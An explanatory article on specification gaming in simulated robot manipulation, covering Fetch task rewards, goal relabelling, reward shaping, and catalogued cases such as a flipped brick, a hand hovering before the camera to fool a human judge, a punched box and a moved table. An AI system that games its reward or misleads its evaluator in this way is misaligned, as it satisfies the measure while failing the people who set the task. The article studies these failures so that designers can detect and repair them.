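# Specification gaming in simulated robotic grasping and stacking: the documented cases and the reward terms behind them

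## How a simulated manipulation task is scored, and what counts as gaming it

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples from across the field in *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind. Their first example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack one brick on another but flipped the first brick over instead, because the reward depended on the height of that brick's bottom face. Explaining such behaviour mostly means finding out what the program computed the reward from.

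A simulated arm is a numerical model of a robot arm with a gripper, which usually has two fingers. A program called a physics engine calculates, in small time steps, how bodies move, collide and slide against each other. The policy is the learned rule that turns the robot's observations into its next action. An episode is one attempt at the task, with a fixed number of time steps. After each step the program computes a number called the reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Later rewards often count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a little below 1. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The designer's intentions affect that process only through the reward and the simulated world.

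### A reward that fits in one line

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, released a set of tasks for the Fetch arm, a real robot with seven degrees of freedom and a two-fingered gripper, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. In the pushing task, the arm has to move a block across a table to a target position, with its fingers locked shut so that it cannot grasp. An action consists of four numbers, three for the movement of the gripper and one for the fingers. According to the *Push* page of the Farama Foundation's current documentation, the policy acts 25 times per simulated second and an episode lasts 50 steps by default, or two simulated seconds.

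The reward is 0 on each step when the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 on every other step. This is a sparse reward, meaning that it depends only on whether the success condition, the test for whether the task is done, holds. The episode does not end on success, because the arm is supposed to keep the block at the target. Ignoring discounting, a policy that never gets the block to the target has a return of −50, and one that delivers it after 20 steps and leaves it there has a return of about −20. A policy that sends the block shooting across the target and off the other side gets 0 for the few steps when the block is within 5 cm, then −1 again.

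The policy observes 25 numbers describing the arm and the block: the positions of the gripper and block, the block's rotation, the displacement of each finger, and various velocities. The reward depends only on the three coordinates of the block and the three of the target, so a block standing on its edge scores the same as one lying flat. The block's speed affects the reward only by changing its position at the next step. The reward does not depend on contact between the gripper and the block, or on the table, which is also missing from the observation.

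Task designers also choose the tolerance. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used an earlier version of these tasks and counted a pushing episode as a success if the box ended less than 7 cm from its target. The box was 5 cm wide, so it could pass without covering any part of its intended spot.

The Fetch tasks also come in a dense variant, where the reward at each step is the negative distance between block and target in metres. This rewards partial progress, which gives an untrained policy the feedback it needs. The dense reward uses the same six coordinates as the sparse one, so it omits the same information, but the two can rank a pair of behaviours in opposite order. Suppose the block starts 15 cm from the target. One policy immediately knocks it to a point 6 cm away, where it stays for the whole 50-step episode. Another spends half the episode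 positioning the gripper and then puts the block exactly on the target. Ignoring the time the block spends moving, the sparse returns are −50 for the first policy and −25 for the second, so the second scores higher. The dense returns are 50 × −0.06 = −3 for the first and 25 × −0.15 = −3.75 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

Plappert and colleagues wrote that a dense reward biases the policy towards a specific strategy. When a robot must turn an object in its hand, it may be better to get a proper grip first, but the dense reward favours moving directly towards the target pose. OpenAI, where the group worked, recommended that everyone use the sparse-reward variants, which it considered more realistic for robotics.

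### Learning from a miss

Sparse rewards make learning difficult at first. An untrained policy almost never brings the block to rest near the target, and it can't learn from fifty identical rewards of −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with goal relabelling, which means training on a failed attempt as if the place the object reached had been the target. Their learning algorithm solved none of three tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing) from sparse rewards alone, but it solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling.

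In an example with invented numbers, the target lies 15 cm to the right of the block. The gripper clips the block with its side on the way down, and the block tumbles 10 cm straight ahead and stops. It was never within 5 cm of the target, so each of the 50 steps earned −1, for a return of −50. The program stores the attempt with those rewards. It then stores a second copy with the target moved to where the block stopped and every reward recomputed. If the block came within 5 cm of that place on step 15, the first 14 steps still earn −1 and the other 36 earn 0. The second copy has a return of −14 and is a good demonstration of how to move a block 10 cm ahead.

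The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* page describes a function that recomputes the reward from the position achieved, the position desired and a slot for additional information, which a designer could use for other quantities. The Fetch reward depends only on the two positions. Whatever motion moved the block therefore gets the credit, including clipping and tumbling, and the policy becomes more likely to use that motion the next time a target lies in that direction. Plappert and colleagues report that the policy learned on the pushing task usually mixes pushing and rolling. The reward has no term for or against rolling, since the task is only to get the box to its place.

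Relabelling is not enough to produce an exploit, a behaviour by which a policy games its specification. The copy with the original target stays in the training data, where a technique that works only by luck will keep failing. The method is biased, though. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that sends the robot into a random state and ends the episode. In hindsight, that action looks like the ideal way to reach whichever state came up. They had not seen this cause trouble in practice. For manipulation, the more ordinary worry is that relabelling makes the first workable technique easy to find, and that technique will probably be a push if the success condition does not distinguish a push from a grasp.

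### Paying for progress

The older remedy for sparse rewards is a shaping reward, an extra reward for partial progress that makes learning easier but has long caused problems. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle stands on a line of four positions with a goal beyond the last one. Every move carries a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. The designer then adds a shaping reward of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives a net reward of 2 and a move back still gives a penalty of 1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. With no discounting and no time limit, riding back and forth forever collects more reward than going to the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 passage by Randløv and Alstrøm, who had the same problem with a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for driving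 towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell published the standard repair in 1999. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, states it compactly. Choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state s a number for how promising it is, and for a step from state s to state s' add

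F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

On Klassen's line the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with γ equal to 1. A move forward still gains a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. These cancel, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as with no bonus.

The general reason is a cancellation. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and since it comes one step later the return counts it γ times, which gives γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at each later step, and after T steps all that remains of the shaping is

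γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting state is the same for every policy, so −Φ(s₀) shifts all returns by the same amount. In a task that never ends, the other term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the usual explanation by noting that single steps around a loop may earn a positive shaping reward, although their sum gives no policy a reason to loop.

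Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential has to be zero in the final state, even when the episode is cut off after a fixed number of steps, as in the Fetch tasks. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but nothing subtracts the potential added by the last step. In a lifting task that used the object's height as its potential without this correction, the leftover term would reward the policy for having the object high up when the episode ended, whether the gripper was holding it or had just thrown it.

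Most shaping in practice is not potential-based. Ordinary shaping gives the current value of Φ as reward at every step, whereas potential-based shaping rewards an improvement in Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this contrast for robot locomotion. The dense Fetch reward is of the ordinary kind (though it replaces the sparse reward instead of adding to it), which is why the careless policy above could score higher under it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus given at every step can favour prolonging the episode. A bonus given once per milestone cannot accumulate in this way, but it can still change which behaviour scores highest.

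As Bahrpeyma reads the 1999 result, only potential-based shaping is safe for all possible worlds, but another kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. Finding a reward term that is not potential-based is therefore a reason to calculate its effect, but does not show that the term is harmful. The guarantee also has a limit that matters more here than in most of the literature, because it protects only the best policy under the original reward. If the success condition accepts a flipped or shoved object, potential-based shaping will preserve the flip or the shove. The guarantee does not cover goal relabelling, which adds no term to the reward and which Bahrpeyma classes as a neighbouring mechanism.

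### Gaming, or just not learning

A robot arm can do the wrong thing without gaming its reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several shaped rewards based on the distance between object and target, and training failed on all their tasks with every one, though Plappert and colleagues later got some learning from dense rewards combined with relabelling. In some of the failed runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all. Their explanation is that the reward penalised moving the box the wrong way, so an arm that could not yet move it precisely did better by leaving it alone. The policy got stuck there, even though bringing the box to the target would have scored higher under the same reward.

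Scoring both the observed and the intended behaviour with the reward as written helps distinguish a learning failure from a specification failure. If the intended behaviour scores clearly higher and the observed behaviour satisfies no particular reward term, the learner failed. If the observed behaviour scores as well or better, the specification failed. Some cases fall in between, where a policy uses a trick to collect one reward term in full, although completing the task would have earned a higher score. This seems to count as gaming, since the trick satisfies the term as written without serving its purpose, but it is also partly a learning failure because the learner stopped early.

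Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to the specification, not the learning algorithm, which has worked as intended. They use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. They also concede that there is no objective way to separate an unwanted trick from a welcome surprise such as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. Similarly, whether the rolling box counts as gaming depends on whether anyone wanted the box to stay upright, which the reward does not specify.

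Their examples point to four places where a specification can fail. The first is the quantity measured, as with the brick with the raised bottom face. The second is the way rewards add up over time. In the video game Coast Runners, a boat that received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course stopped racing and circled to hit the same blocks repeatedly. The third is an assumption about the simulated world, often one that nobody knew they were making. For example, a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the designer had not thought the physics would permit. The fourth is the judge, when a person or a learned model of that person's judgements replaces a formula. In one such case, a simulated hand got credit for grasping by hovering between the camera and the object.

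A single case can belong to two of these categories. For example, a reward based on a block's position in the room measures the wrong quantity if the designer cared about its position on the table, but this mismatch shows only when the assumption that the table stays still is false.

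## Where the reports come from, and how to trace one to its reward term

Most retellings of these cases come from one of three collections. The compilers checked their material to different standards, so one collection may give the experimenter's own account of a behaviour while another gives a one-line summary by someone who wasn't involved in the experiment.

### Three collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public spreadsheet of specification gaming in April 2018. She merged the first 30 examples from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Anyone can submit a case through a form, and submissions later brought the total to 50. Krakovna puts the entries into a common format, tidies the summaries and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising or clumsy. Each entry has a title, a sentence or two of description, the original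 source and usually the name of whoever passed the case on. When the list stood at 50, she estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it, which is hardly enough time to contact the researchers behind each case, so an entry is best treated as a pointer to the original source.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet kept in a public code repository, has 62 entries, and at least one is slightly wrong. According to the bicycle entry, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist learned to circle the goal, but they reported that it circled the starting point.

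Fourteen of the 62 entries come directly or indirectly from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection published by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018). It covers evolutionary computation, in which a program scores a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. The scoring function, called the fitness function, plays the role of the return in reinforcement learning. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission, including the people who ran the experiments, became a co-author. The organisers also tried to validate the stories with the original scientists. Because the organisers picked striking cases, the collection can't show how often such things happen.

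The most recent collection, *AI Finds A Way*, extends the idea to the rest of machine learning with 26 anecdotes. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) advertised for stories on social media, approached some researchers directly, and asked anyone who knew a story second-hand to suggest someone who could tell it first-hand. Sixteen anecdotes are new accounts from the scientists involved. The other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts, in some cases with follow-up questions to the people concerned. The collection puts the researchers' own words in block quotations and gives the source of every anecdote in a supplement, which makes it the easiest of the three to check. It mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would deceive or blackmail a person.

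These sources contain few cases involving robot arms. The only simulated grasping case in Dharna and colleagues, the hovering hand, comes from a 2017 OpenAI blog post. The same case appears in Krakovna and colleagues' essay and in Krakovna's list, so all three accounts rest on a single observation.

Some people also contributed to more than one of these sources. Krakovna, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on the 2026 collection. Matthew Rahtz and Jan Leike, who each submitted a manipulation case to the list, co-wrote the 2020 essay. Finding a case in two of these sources therefore adds very little evidence beyond finding it in one.

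### What stands behind each manipulation entry

Seven of the 62 entries concern robots or other simulated agents that handle objects. The flipped brick, listed as "Lego stacking", comes from experiments that Popov, Heess and colleagues describe in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). "Block moving", where the arm moves the table, comes from a GitHub issue that someone named Chopra filed in 2018. For "Gripper", in which an arm forces its disabled fingers open, the list cites a 2015 paper by Ecarlat and colleagues. It attributes the hovering hand, listed as "Robot hand", to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues but links to OpenAI's blog.

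The remaining three are less well known. In "Goal classifiers", from a 2019 blog post by Singh, an arm gets a learned classifier to register success without pushing the object to its marker. In "Wall Sensor Stack", from a 2019 paper by Le Paine and colleagues, an agent keeps a sensor active without building the stack that should press on it. In "Pancake", posted in 2018 on a site run by the game-engine company Unity, a robot throws its pancake as high as it can.

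These sources differ in how much a reader can check. The best is a paper that prints the reward, followed by a paper or a post by the researchers themselves that mentions the failure without giving the full reward. A video alone shows that something happened but not what the program was computing. A forum post or GitHub issue is usually one person's unreviewed account. A list entry that cites no source is hearsay, and none of the seven is in that category.

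| Entry | Who passed it on | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lego stacking | Alex Irpan | Paper that states its reward, with a video |
| Gripper | Lehman and colleagues | First-hand account in their collection, with a video |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Gwern Branwen | Paper that mentions the failure |
| Goal classifiers | Jan Leike | Researcher's blog post, with an animation |
| Robot hand | No name given | Company blog post, with an animation |
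| Pancake | Cosmin Paduraru | Animation |
| Block moving | Matthew Rahtz | GitHub issue |

The grades need careful reading because a report has to establish both that the behaviour happened and what the program was rewarding at the time. "Block moving" has the weakest evidence in the table that the behaviour happened, but the issue concerns OpenAI's public pushing task, so anyone can look up the reward. The reward may be harder to trace from a passing remark in a peer-reviewed paper about a private simulator.

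Even reports with the top grade leave gaps. For the grasping task by Popov and colleagues, the list links to a point 27 seconds into the paper's own video, and the paper gives the reward condition as "Brick 1 above table". The reward is one on success and zero otherwise unless the paper notes a different scheme, and a separate section covers shaping rewards. But "above table" does not specify which part of the brick must be above the table, and whether a flip counts depends on that.

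A paper may also print a different reward from the one that produced the exploit. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. If researchers found an exploit early and fixed the reward, the paper may print only the fixed version. It therefore helps to check that the behaviour and the formula come from the same version of the experiment.

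The list may also name the wrong source. Lehman and colleagues describe the experiment with the disabled gripper as a follow-up to the one by Ecarlat and colleagues, whose 2015 paper may therefore cover only the arm with working fingers.

### Five steps from a story to a reward term

An invented example shows how to trace a report. Suppose a list includes a report that a simulated arm, rewarded for lifting a cube, learned to hold its empty hand in the air. Each episode lasts 50 steps at 25 steps per second, as in the Fetch tasks, and rewards are not discounted.

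1. Find the first-hand report. Here the entry leads to a blog post by the programmer, who wanted a lifted cube but paid the arm for the height of its gripper. "Rewarded for lifting" was the list's summary of what she intended. Scoring rules blur in retelling even when the collectors are careful. In the summary by Dharna and colleagues, a person judged whether the robot hand was holding the object. In the OpenAI post that they quote, the person picked the better of two video clips, which is a different rule.

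2. Write the condition as the program computed it. This means giving the units and the reference point, which is the point on the object or gripper whose position the reward reads. In the invented case, the reward at each step is the height in metres, above the table top, of the point midway between the fingertips. The cube does not appear in it at all. If a word such as "lifted" or "stacked" is still in the condition, this step isn't finished, because the program must have tested for it somehow.

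3. Compare the return of the exploit with that of the intended behaviour. Say the gripper can rise to 0.5 m, and ignore the time it spends travelling. An arm that raises its empty hand at once and keeps it there collects 50 × 0.5 = 25. An arm that spends 20 steps down at the table getting hold of the cube, and then lifts it, collects 30 × 0.5 = 15. Every step spent on the grasp costs half a point, so a better learner would only abandon the cube more reliably. Sometimes the first-hand report includes a comparison of this kind. OpenAI's post on the circling boat in Coast Runners put its score at 20 percent above the human average, and higher than finishing the course normally could earn.

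4. Name the assumption that failed. The programmer assumed that a gripper on its way up would have the cube in it. One sentence like this is more useful than a category. Dharna and colleagues divide their cases into flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, and admit that the boundary is fuzzy. In one of their examples, agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II ran out of the area in which they had control, and the game's competent built-in player took over and won for them. The developers changed the boundary, so the case counts as an environment problem. Had they penalised the handover instead, it would have counted as a reward problem. The failed assumption, that the agents would be the ones doing the fighting, is the same in both versions.

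5. State the smallest repair and what would still pass it. The obvious repair is to pay for the height of the cube above its resting position. The empty hand now earns nothing and the careful lift still earns 15. But a throw also raises the cube. If the throw peaks at 1 m, the cube is in the air for about 0.9 seconds, or 23 steps, at an average height of two-thirds of a metre, which comes to roughly 15 as well. A higher throw beats the lift.

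The programmer could then count the cube's height only while both fingers touch it. That rules out the throw, but a cube balanced on top of two closed fingers would still earn the full reward. Balancing may be good enough if the next task is to put the cube on a shelf, but it won't be if the arm has to turn the cube over.

Changing a reward term to stop one exploit can allow another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then measured how far the block that had been lowest at the start got from the ground. Scores for some very tall creatures rose nearly tenfold. These creatures had a heavy head on top of a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground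 and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

Krcah's first measure failed because it ignored the creature's starting height. The second corrected for that, but it worked only if the lowest block stayed lowest. From the scores alone, the result looked like a breakthrough, and Krcah found the trick by watching the creatures move. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise anyone training in simulation to look at the solutions regularly. For a simulated arm, that means playing back whole episodes, including the best-scoring ones, after every change to the reward.

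## Pushing, sliding or throwing an object that was meant to be grasped

In the Fetch pick-and-place task, the arm is supposed to pick up a block and carry it to a target. The reward, which is the same as in the pushing task, depends only on whether the block is within 5 cm of the target. When the target is on the table, a policy that pushes the block there earns as much as one that grips, lifts and places it in the same time.

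More generally, two motions that move the block through the same positions at the same times have the same return, whatever the fingers do. No learning algorithm can distinguish them by the reward.

Whether the push is an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. Plappert and colleagues describe the task as grasping a box and moving it to the target, which would make pushing the box a mild case of gaming the reward. On its *Pick And Place* page, which documents the current version, the Farama Foundation describes the task as moving a block to a target position on the table or in mid-air, which would make the same push a good solution. Pushing is often sensible if the designer just needs the block moved, but if the task is practice for putting cups in a cupboard, a policy that pushes hasn't learned the intended skill.

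### Putting the target where a push cannot reach

Andrychowicz and colleagues anticipated this problem and placed every pick-and-place target in the air, between 10 and 45 cm up, "in order to force the robot to grasp (and not just push)". Their box was 5 cm wide, so its centre rested 2.5 cm above the table. If they measured target heights from the table top, the lowest target was 7.5 cm above that centre, only just outside their 7 cm tolerance.

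When every target was in the air, the researchers could not train a policy. An untrained arm hardly ever grasps a box by accident, and goal relabelling probably didn't help much at first, because a box that never leaves the table produces only relabelled targets on the table. The arm would have been practising pushes to places where the task never put a target. The researchers therefore recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training episodes from it. From that state, even clumsy movements carry the box through the air, and relabelling can turn them into examples of carrying.

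In a footnote, they add that they later managed without the recorded state by putting the target sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. Plappert and colleagues adopted this mixture for the public version of the task and dropped the held-box start. Neither paper explains why the mixture works, but the table targets probably give the arm some early successes that teach it to approach the box and control where it goes. The arm can reach those targets by pushing, though, so the change that made training easier also brought back targets that don't require a grasp.

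Later papers set the target height differently. *MaMiC* (2019), which tested a training curriculum on variants of the Fetch tasks, used a version whose target was always in the air. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a block-picking task in which the target moves around horizontally but always has the same height, and an episode succeeds if the block is within 5 cm of it. The robot therefore has to lift the block only if the target is more than 5 cm above the block's resting height. If the target is lower than that, pushing the block underneath it is enough.

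In the pushing task, by contrast, an arm with working fingers could grip the box, carry it to the target and still earn the reward, so the designers locked the fingers. *Next-Future* (2025), which trains robot arms on the same family of tasks, still keeps them closed for this reason. *panda-gym* (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the Fetch tasks for another robot arm, the Franka Panda, and removed the finger command from the action for pushing. Locking the gripper prevents grasping but not other ways of moving the box, so the Fetch arm could still roll it.

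### How often a policy that only pushes succeeds

If a policy can push the block to any point on the table but never lifts it, its success rate on pick-and-place depends on how the program draws the target heights. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the centre of the block starts at a height of 0.42 m, and the program sets the target's height by adding to this an offset drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.45 m. The documentation also says that targets can lie on the table but doesn't give their share, so we assume that half of them do and that the program adds the offset only to the other half.

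The policy succeeds on all the table targets. It also succeeds on airborne targets less than 5 cm above the centre of the resting block, because a block directly underneath is within the tolerance. These make up 5/45, or one-ninth, of the airborne targets. The total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 1/9 ≈ 0.556,

or about 56 percent. Imprecise pushing lowers it slightly. If the block stops 3 cm to one side of the target, the remaining vertical tolerance is √(5² − 3²) = 4 cm, which reduces the total to about 54 percent. The assumption about the table matters far more. If the program added the offset to every target, the policy would succeed in only 11 percent of episodes.

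A success rate of 56 percent looks like a half-trained grasping policy. Breaking it down by target height separates the two:

| Height of target above the resting block's centre | Share of targets | Policy that only pushes | Unreliable grasping policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (on the table) | 50% | 100% | 56% |
| Above 0 and below 5 cm | 5.6% | 100% | 56% |
| 5 to 45 cm | 44.4% | 0% | 56% |
| All targets | 100% | 56% | 56% |

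A policy that really grasps would be more reliable at some heights than at others, but it would succeed at some of the high targets. Checking this needs no extra experiments, because Plappert and colleagues tested each policy on 190 episodes (10 for each of 19 workers). With the assumed mixture, about 84 of those would have targets that no push can reach, and a policy that fails all of them is easy to spot.

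Gallouédec and colleagues' results show why an overall success rate can be hard to interpret. With DDPG, the learning algorithm used in the original Fetch experiments, their arm reached a success rate of 100 percent at pushing after 30,000 time steps and about 50 percent at pick-and-place after 1.6 million. They say the pick-and-place targets lie in a volume 20 cm high above the table. If the heights are uniform and start from the centre of the resting cube, a policy that only pushes would succeed a quarter of the time. If the program also put a third of the targets on the table, that policy would reach 50 percent. Nothing suggests that their arm was only pushing, but a success rate averaged over all heights can't rule it out.

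The Max Planck Society's *Source code for trifinger_simulation.tasks.move_cube* divides the goals into four difficulty levels. Level 1 puts the cube's target on the table, level 2 at a fixed point in the air, level 3 at a random point in the air, and level 4 adds a required orientation. Reporting results by level separates the targets that a push can reach from most of those that it can't.

Suppose a push takes 20 steps and a grasp takes 25, in episodes of 50 steps without discounting. A policy that only pushes earns −20 on the targets it can reach and −50 on the rest, for an average of about −33. A policy that always grasps earns −25, so one that only pushes has partly failed to learn. But a policy that pushes when it can and grasps otherwise averages about −22, the best of the three. With these numbers, better training leads to an arm that can grasp but still pushes the block to most of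 its targets. A designer who wants a grasp every time has to change the reward or the targets.

Throwing is less of a problem in this task. A block tossed straight up through an airborne target stays within 5 cm of it for at most about 0.29 seconds, or seven steps. A single toss therefore earns −43 at best. Andrychowicz and colleagues also counted success only at the end of the episode, when a tossed block has normally come down.

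### Punching a box over a wall

Throwing earns reward when the block can come to rest at the target. Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani (2019), in *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built tasks of this kind by modifying the Fetch sliding task. A box had to reach a target on the far side of an obstacle, which was a ditch 2 cm deep and 2.5 cm wide in one version and a wall 3 cm high in another. In both, the targets lay 25 to 55 cm from the gripper's starting position, too far for the arm to carry the box there. A third version kept the wall but placed some targets within reach.

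Vargas and colleagues kept the sparse Fetch reward because they didn't want a dense reward to lead the robot towards their own solution. Episodes lasted 60 steps. They expected the robot to learn to throw.

The policy first learned to punch the box: the gripper pressed it hard against the table and let go, and the box sprang over the obstacle towards the target. Punching was quicker to learn than throwing, which requires better control of the fingers. The policy's observations did not include the box's elasticity, weight or friction with the table, so it had to learn by trial and error how hard and where to press. With more training, it also learned to grip the box and throw it. Throwing often earned more reward, especially at the wall, which blocked punches aimed at nearby targets. The policy was more likely to punch for distant targets.

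The best episodes had returns of about −10. The gripper needed around six steps to reach the box and another four or five to send it over. A throw that missed on the far side usually led to the full penalty of −60, since the arm could no longer reach the box to try again. If the box was still within reach after a first attempt, the policy tried again until it succeeded or time ran out. Vargas and colleagues call this persistence and compare it to human behaviour, but they recognise it as a by-product of the reward, which penalises every step until the box arrives.

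The researchers count both techniques as solutions, and they are right by their own definition of creativity, which is autonomously finding new ways around obstacles to reach a given goal. The goal here was only to get the box to the target. They had ruled out carrying by putting the targets out of reach, and they did not intend the arm to use any other particular method. The same reward would have produced the same punch if the box had represented a crate of eggs, and in that case the punch would have been an exploit.

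The punch also depends on how the simulator treats contact. Vargas and colleagues attribute it to a flexible box, but MuJoCo usually models a box as a rigid body and lets the contact between bodies give slightly under load. The energy may therefore have come from the contact model, in which case a real 2 kg box might not bounce at all. All the experiments were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that the quality of the simulation limits them.

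The researchers changed the program to record when the robot gripped the box and when it moved the box without gripping it. The reward did not use this information, but they used it to plot punches and grabs against the distance to the target. Designers of any similar task can keep the same log to count how many successful episodes included a grasp.

### Arms that push, pin and scoop

Recent work uses pushing to prepare for a grasp, which makes it harder to treat pushing as a fault. *Uni-PNP* (2026) trains a single policy to combine grasping with non-prehensile manipulation (moving an object without holding it). The policy may slide an object across the table, tip it up to expose a side that the fingers can hold, and then grasp it. The researchers distinguish these phases by finger closure, fingertip contact and whether the table is supporting the object. In *Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation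 for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity* (2025), an arm pushes a box against a wall or to the edge of a table so that its hand can grasp it. An attempt counts as successful only if the hand is holding the object steadily more than 10 cm up at the end.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that was not trained with a reward for its tasks. A general-purpose AI model controls the arm by writing and running code while it looks at camera images, and it has no ready-made skills for grasping or pushing. In one trial on a real robot, the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate. The gripper couldn't open far enough to grasp the bowl, which was resting upside down on top of a bin, and the fingers couldn't reach beneath it either. The arm gripped the plate by its rim, slid it against the side of the bin and, without ever holding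 the bowl, pushed the bowl along until it fell onto the plate. The arm succeeded in seven of nine trials with this instruction, and in the other two the bowl rolled off the table.

In a simulated task, the same system had to clear away a pomegranate 11 cm wide with a gripper that opened to only 8.5 cm. It pressed the fruit against the wall of a crate and rolled it up and over the rim. In other episodes it pinned an oversized object against something heavier, slid the open gripper underneath and lifted the object like a forklift. Such behaviors were rare. Bagherieh and colleagues searched 1,200 simulated episodes for recurring skills and found pushing in 4 percent and dragging in 1 percent.

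These behaviours aren't exploits, though they resemble those a position-only reward allows, because the instructions specified where the object should end up and an ordinary grasp was impossible. The case is different when a trained arm pushes a 5 cm block it could have gripped, at least if the designer asked for a grasp. The simulated tasks also show that checks on the final state can reject successful results. In one set of 1,200 episodes the arm failed 173 times, and Bagherieh and colleagues blame 44 of those failures on a checking program that rejected a result satisfying the instruction.

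Sometimes a bad hold becomes a problem only at a later stage of the task. *ADEPT* (2026) first trains a robot hand to move many kinds of objects into required poses, then trains it further on particular jobs such as inserting a peg. A common failure was to hold the peg from below, which worked for positioning it but not for insertion, where the hand must hold it from above with its legs pointing down at the hole. Further training on the whole task eliminated holds from below, without a rule about where the hand should be. The task ruled out only grips that made insertion impossible, so policies trained on insertion from scratch found other odd grips that worked, such as holding the peg between the index and little fingers.

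### Rewards that favour or require a grasp

A reward can favour grasping without measuring it. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) train a simulated Panda arm to lift a block to at least 17 cm. Each step is scored on four terms. The arm gets up to 4 points for how close the block is to a point 20 cm above its starting position, with a small allowance for tilt, and up to 8 for how close the gripper is to the block. It gets another 2 points for having the block within 3 cm of the 20 cm height and 0.25 for not hitting the floor. The reward is the amount by which the score exceeds its previous best in the episode. No term depends on whether the arm has grasped the block, although the policy observes this.

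Pushing the block along the floor earns almost nothing here because it moves the block away from the point above its starting position. With the gripper at an upright block on the floor, the score is about 9.4. If the arm tosses the block to 20 cm and the gripper is 10 cm below it at that moment, the score rises by 1.2 to about 10.6. If the gripper carries the block to the same height, the score rises by 4.9 to 14.25. Carrying adds about four times as much as throwing because the distance between gripper and block has a large weight in the reward. That distance term would not distinguish a grip from a scoop that kept the block equally close.

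The more direct approach is to test for the grasp. The reward code printed in *FOCUS* (2026), also for a Panda arm, includes a function that reports a grasp when the contact force on the object exceeds a threshold and the fingers are closed by more than a set fraction of their range. In the settings used for picking and placing, the force threshold is 0.3 and the fraction is one-half. Each finger can move 4 cm, so the fingers are closed far enough whenever the gap between them is less than 4 cm.

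A fully closed gripper pushing a block along the table meets both conditions of the grasp test. A gripper properly holding a block 5 cm wide, like the one in the early Fetch experiments, fails the second because the block keeps the fingers too far apart. The thresholds may suit the objects the researchers used, and the reward's settings also include a lift height of 3 cm, which a push along a flat table wouldn't reach. But someone who copied only the grasp test into another task could end up rewarding the push and rejecting the grasp. A safer test would require contact on the inner face of each finger and a gap close to the object's width. Closed fingers would then fail, whether they were pushing the block or balancing it on top.

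## Moving the table and forcing open a disabled gripper

According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table reached the goal by moving the table instead. The arm was trained with hindsight experience replay, the goal relabelling method from the early Fetch experiments. The entry cites issue 920 in the code repository of OpenAI Gym, a public collection of training environments. Chopra filed the issue in 2018 about a task called FetchPush-v0.

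The only source for this case is that one line, which doesn't describe how the arm moved the table, how far or how often. The report is unconfirmed, but it's worth examining because other designers still write rewards like the one in this task.

### What would let the table move

In MuJoCo, the simulator behind the Fetch tasks, an ordinary body can move only if the model gives it a joint. Even a loose block needs one to slide or fall. A table attached to the room without a joint stays fixed however hard the arm pushes it. So if the report is right, the table in FetchPush-v0 probably had a joint. A designer might add one just to set the table's position at the start of an episode and forget that it also lets the arm push the table. If the table had no joint, Chopra was probably mistaken about what moved.

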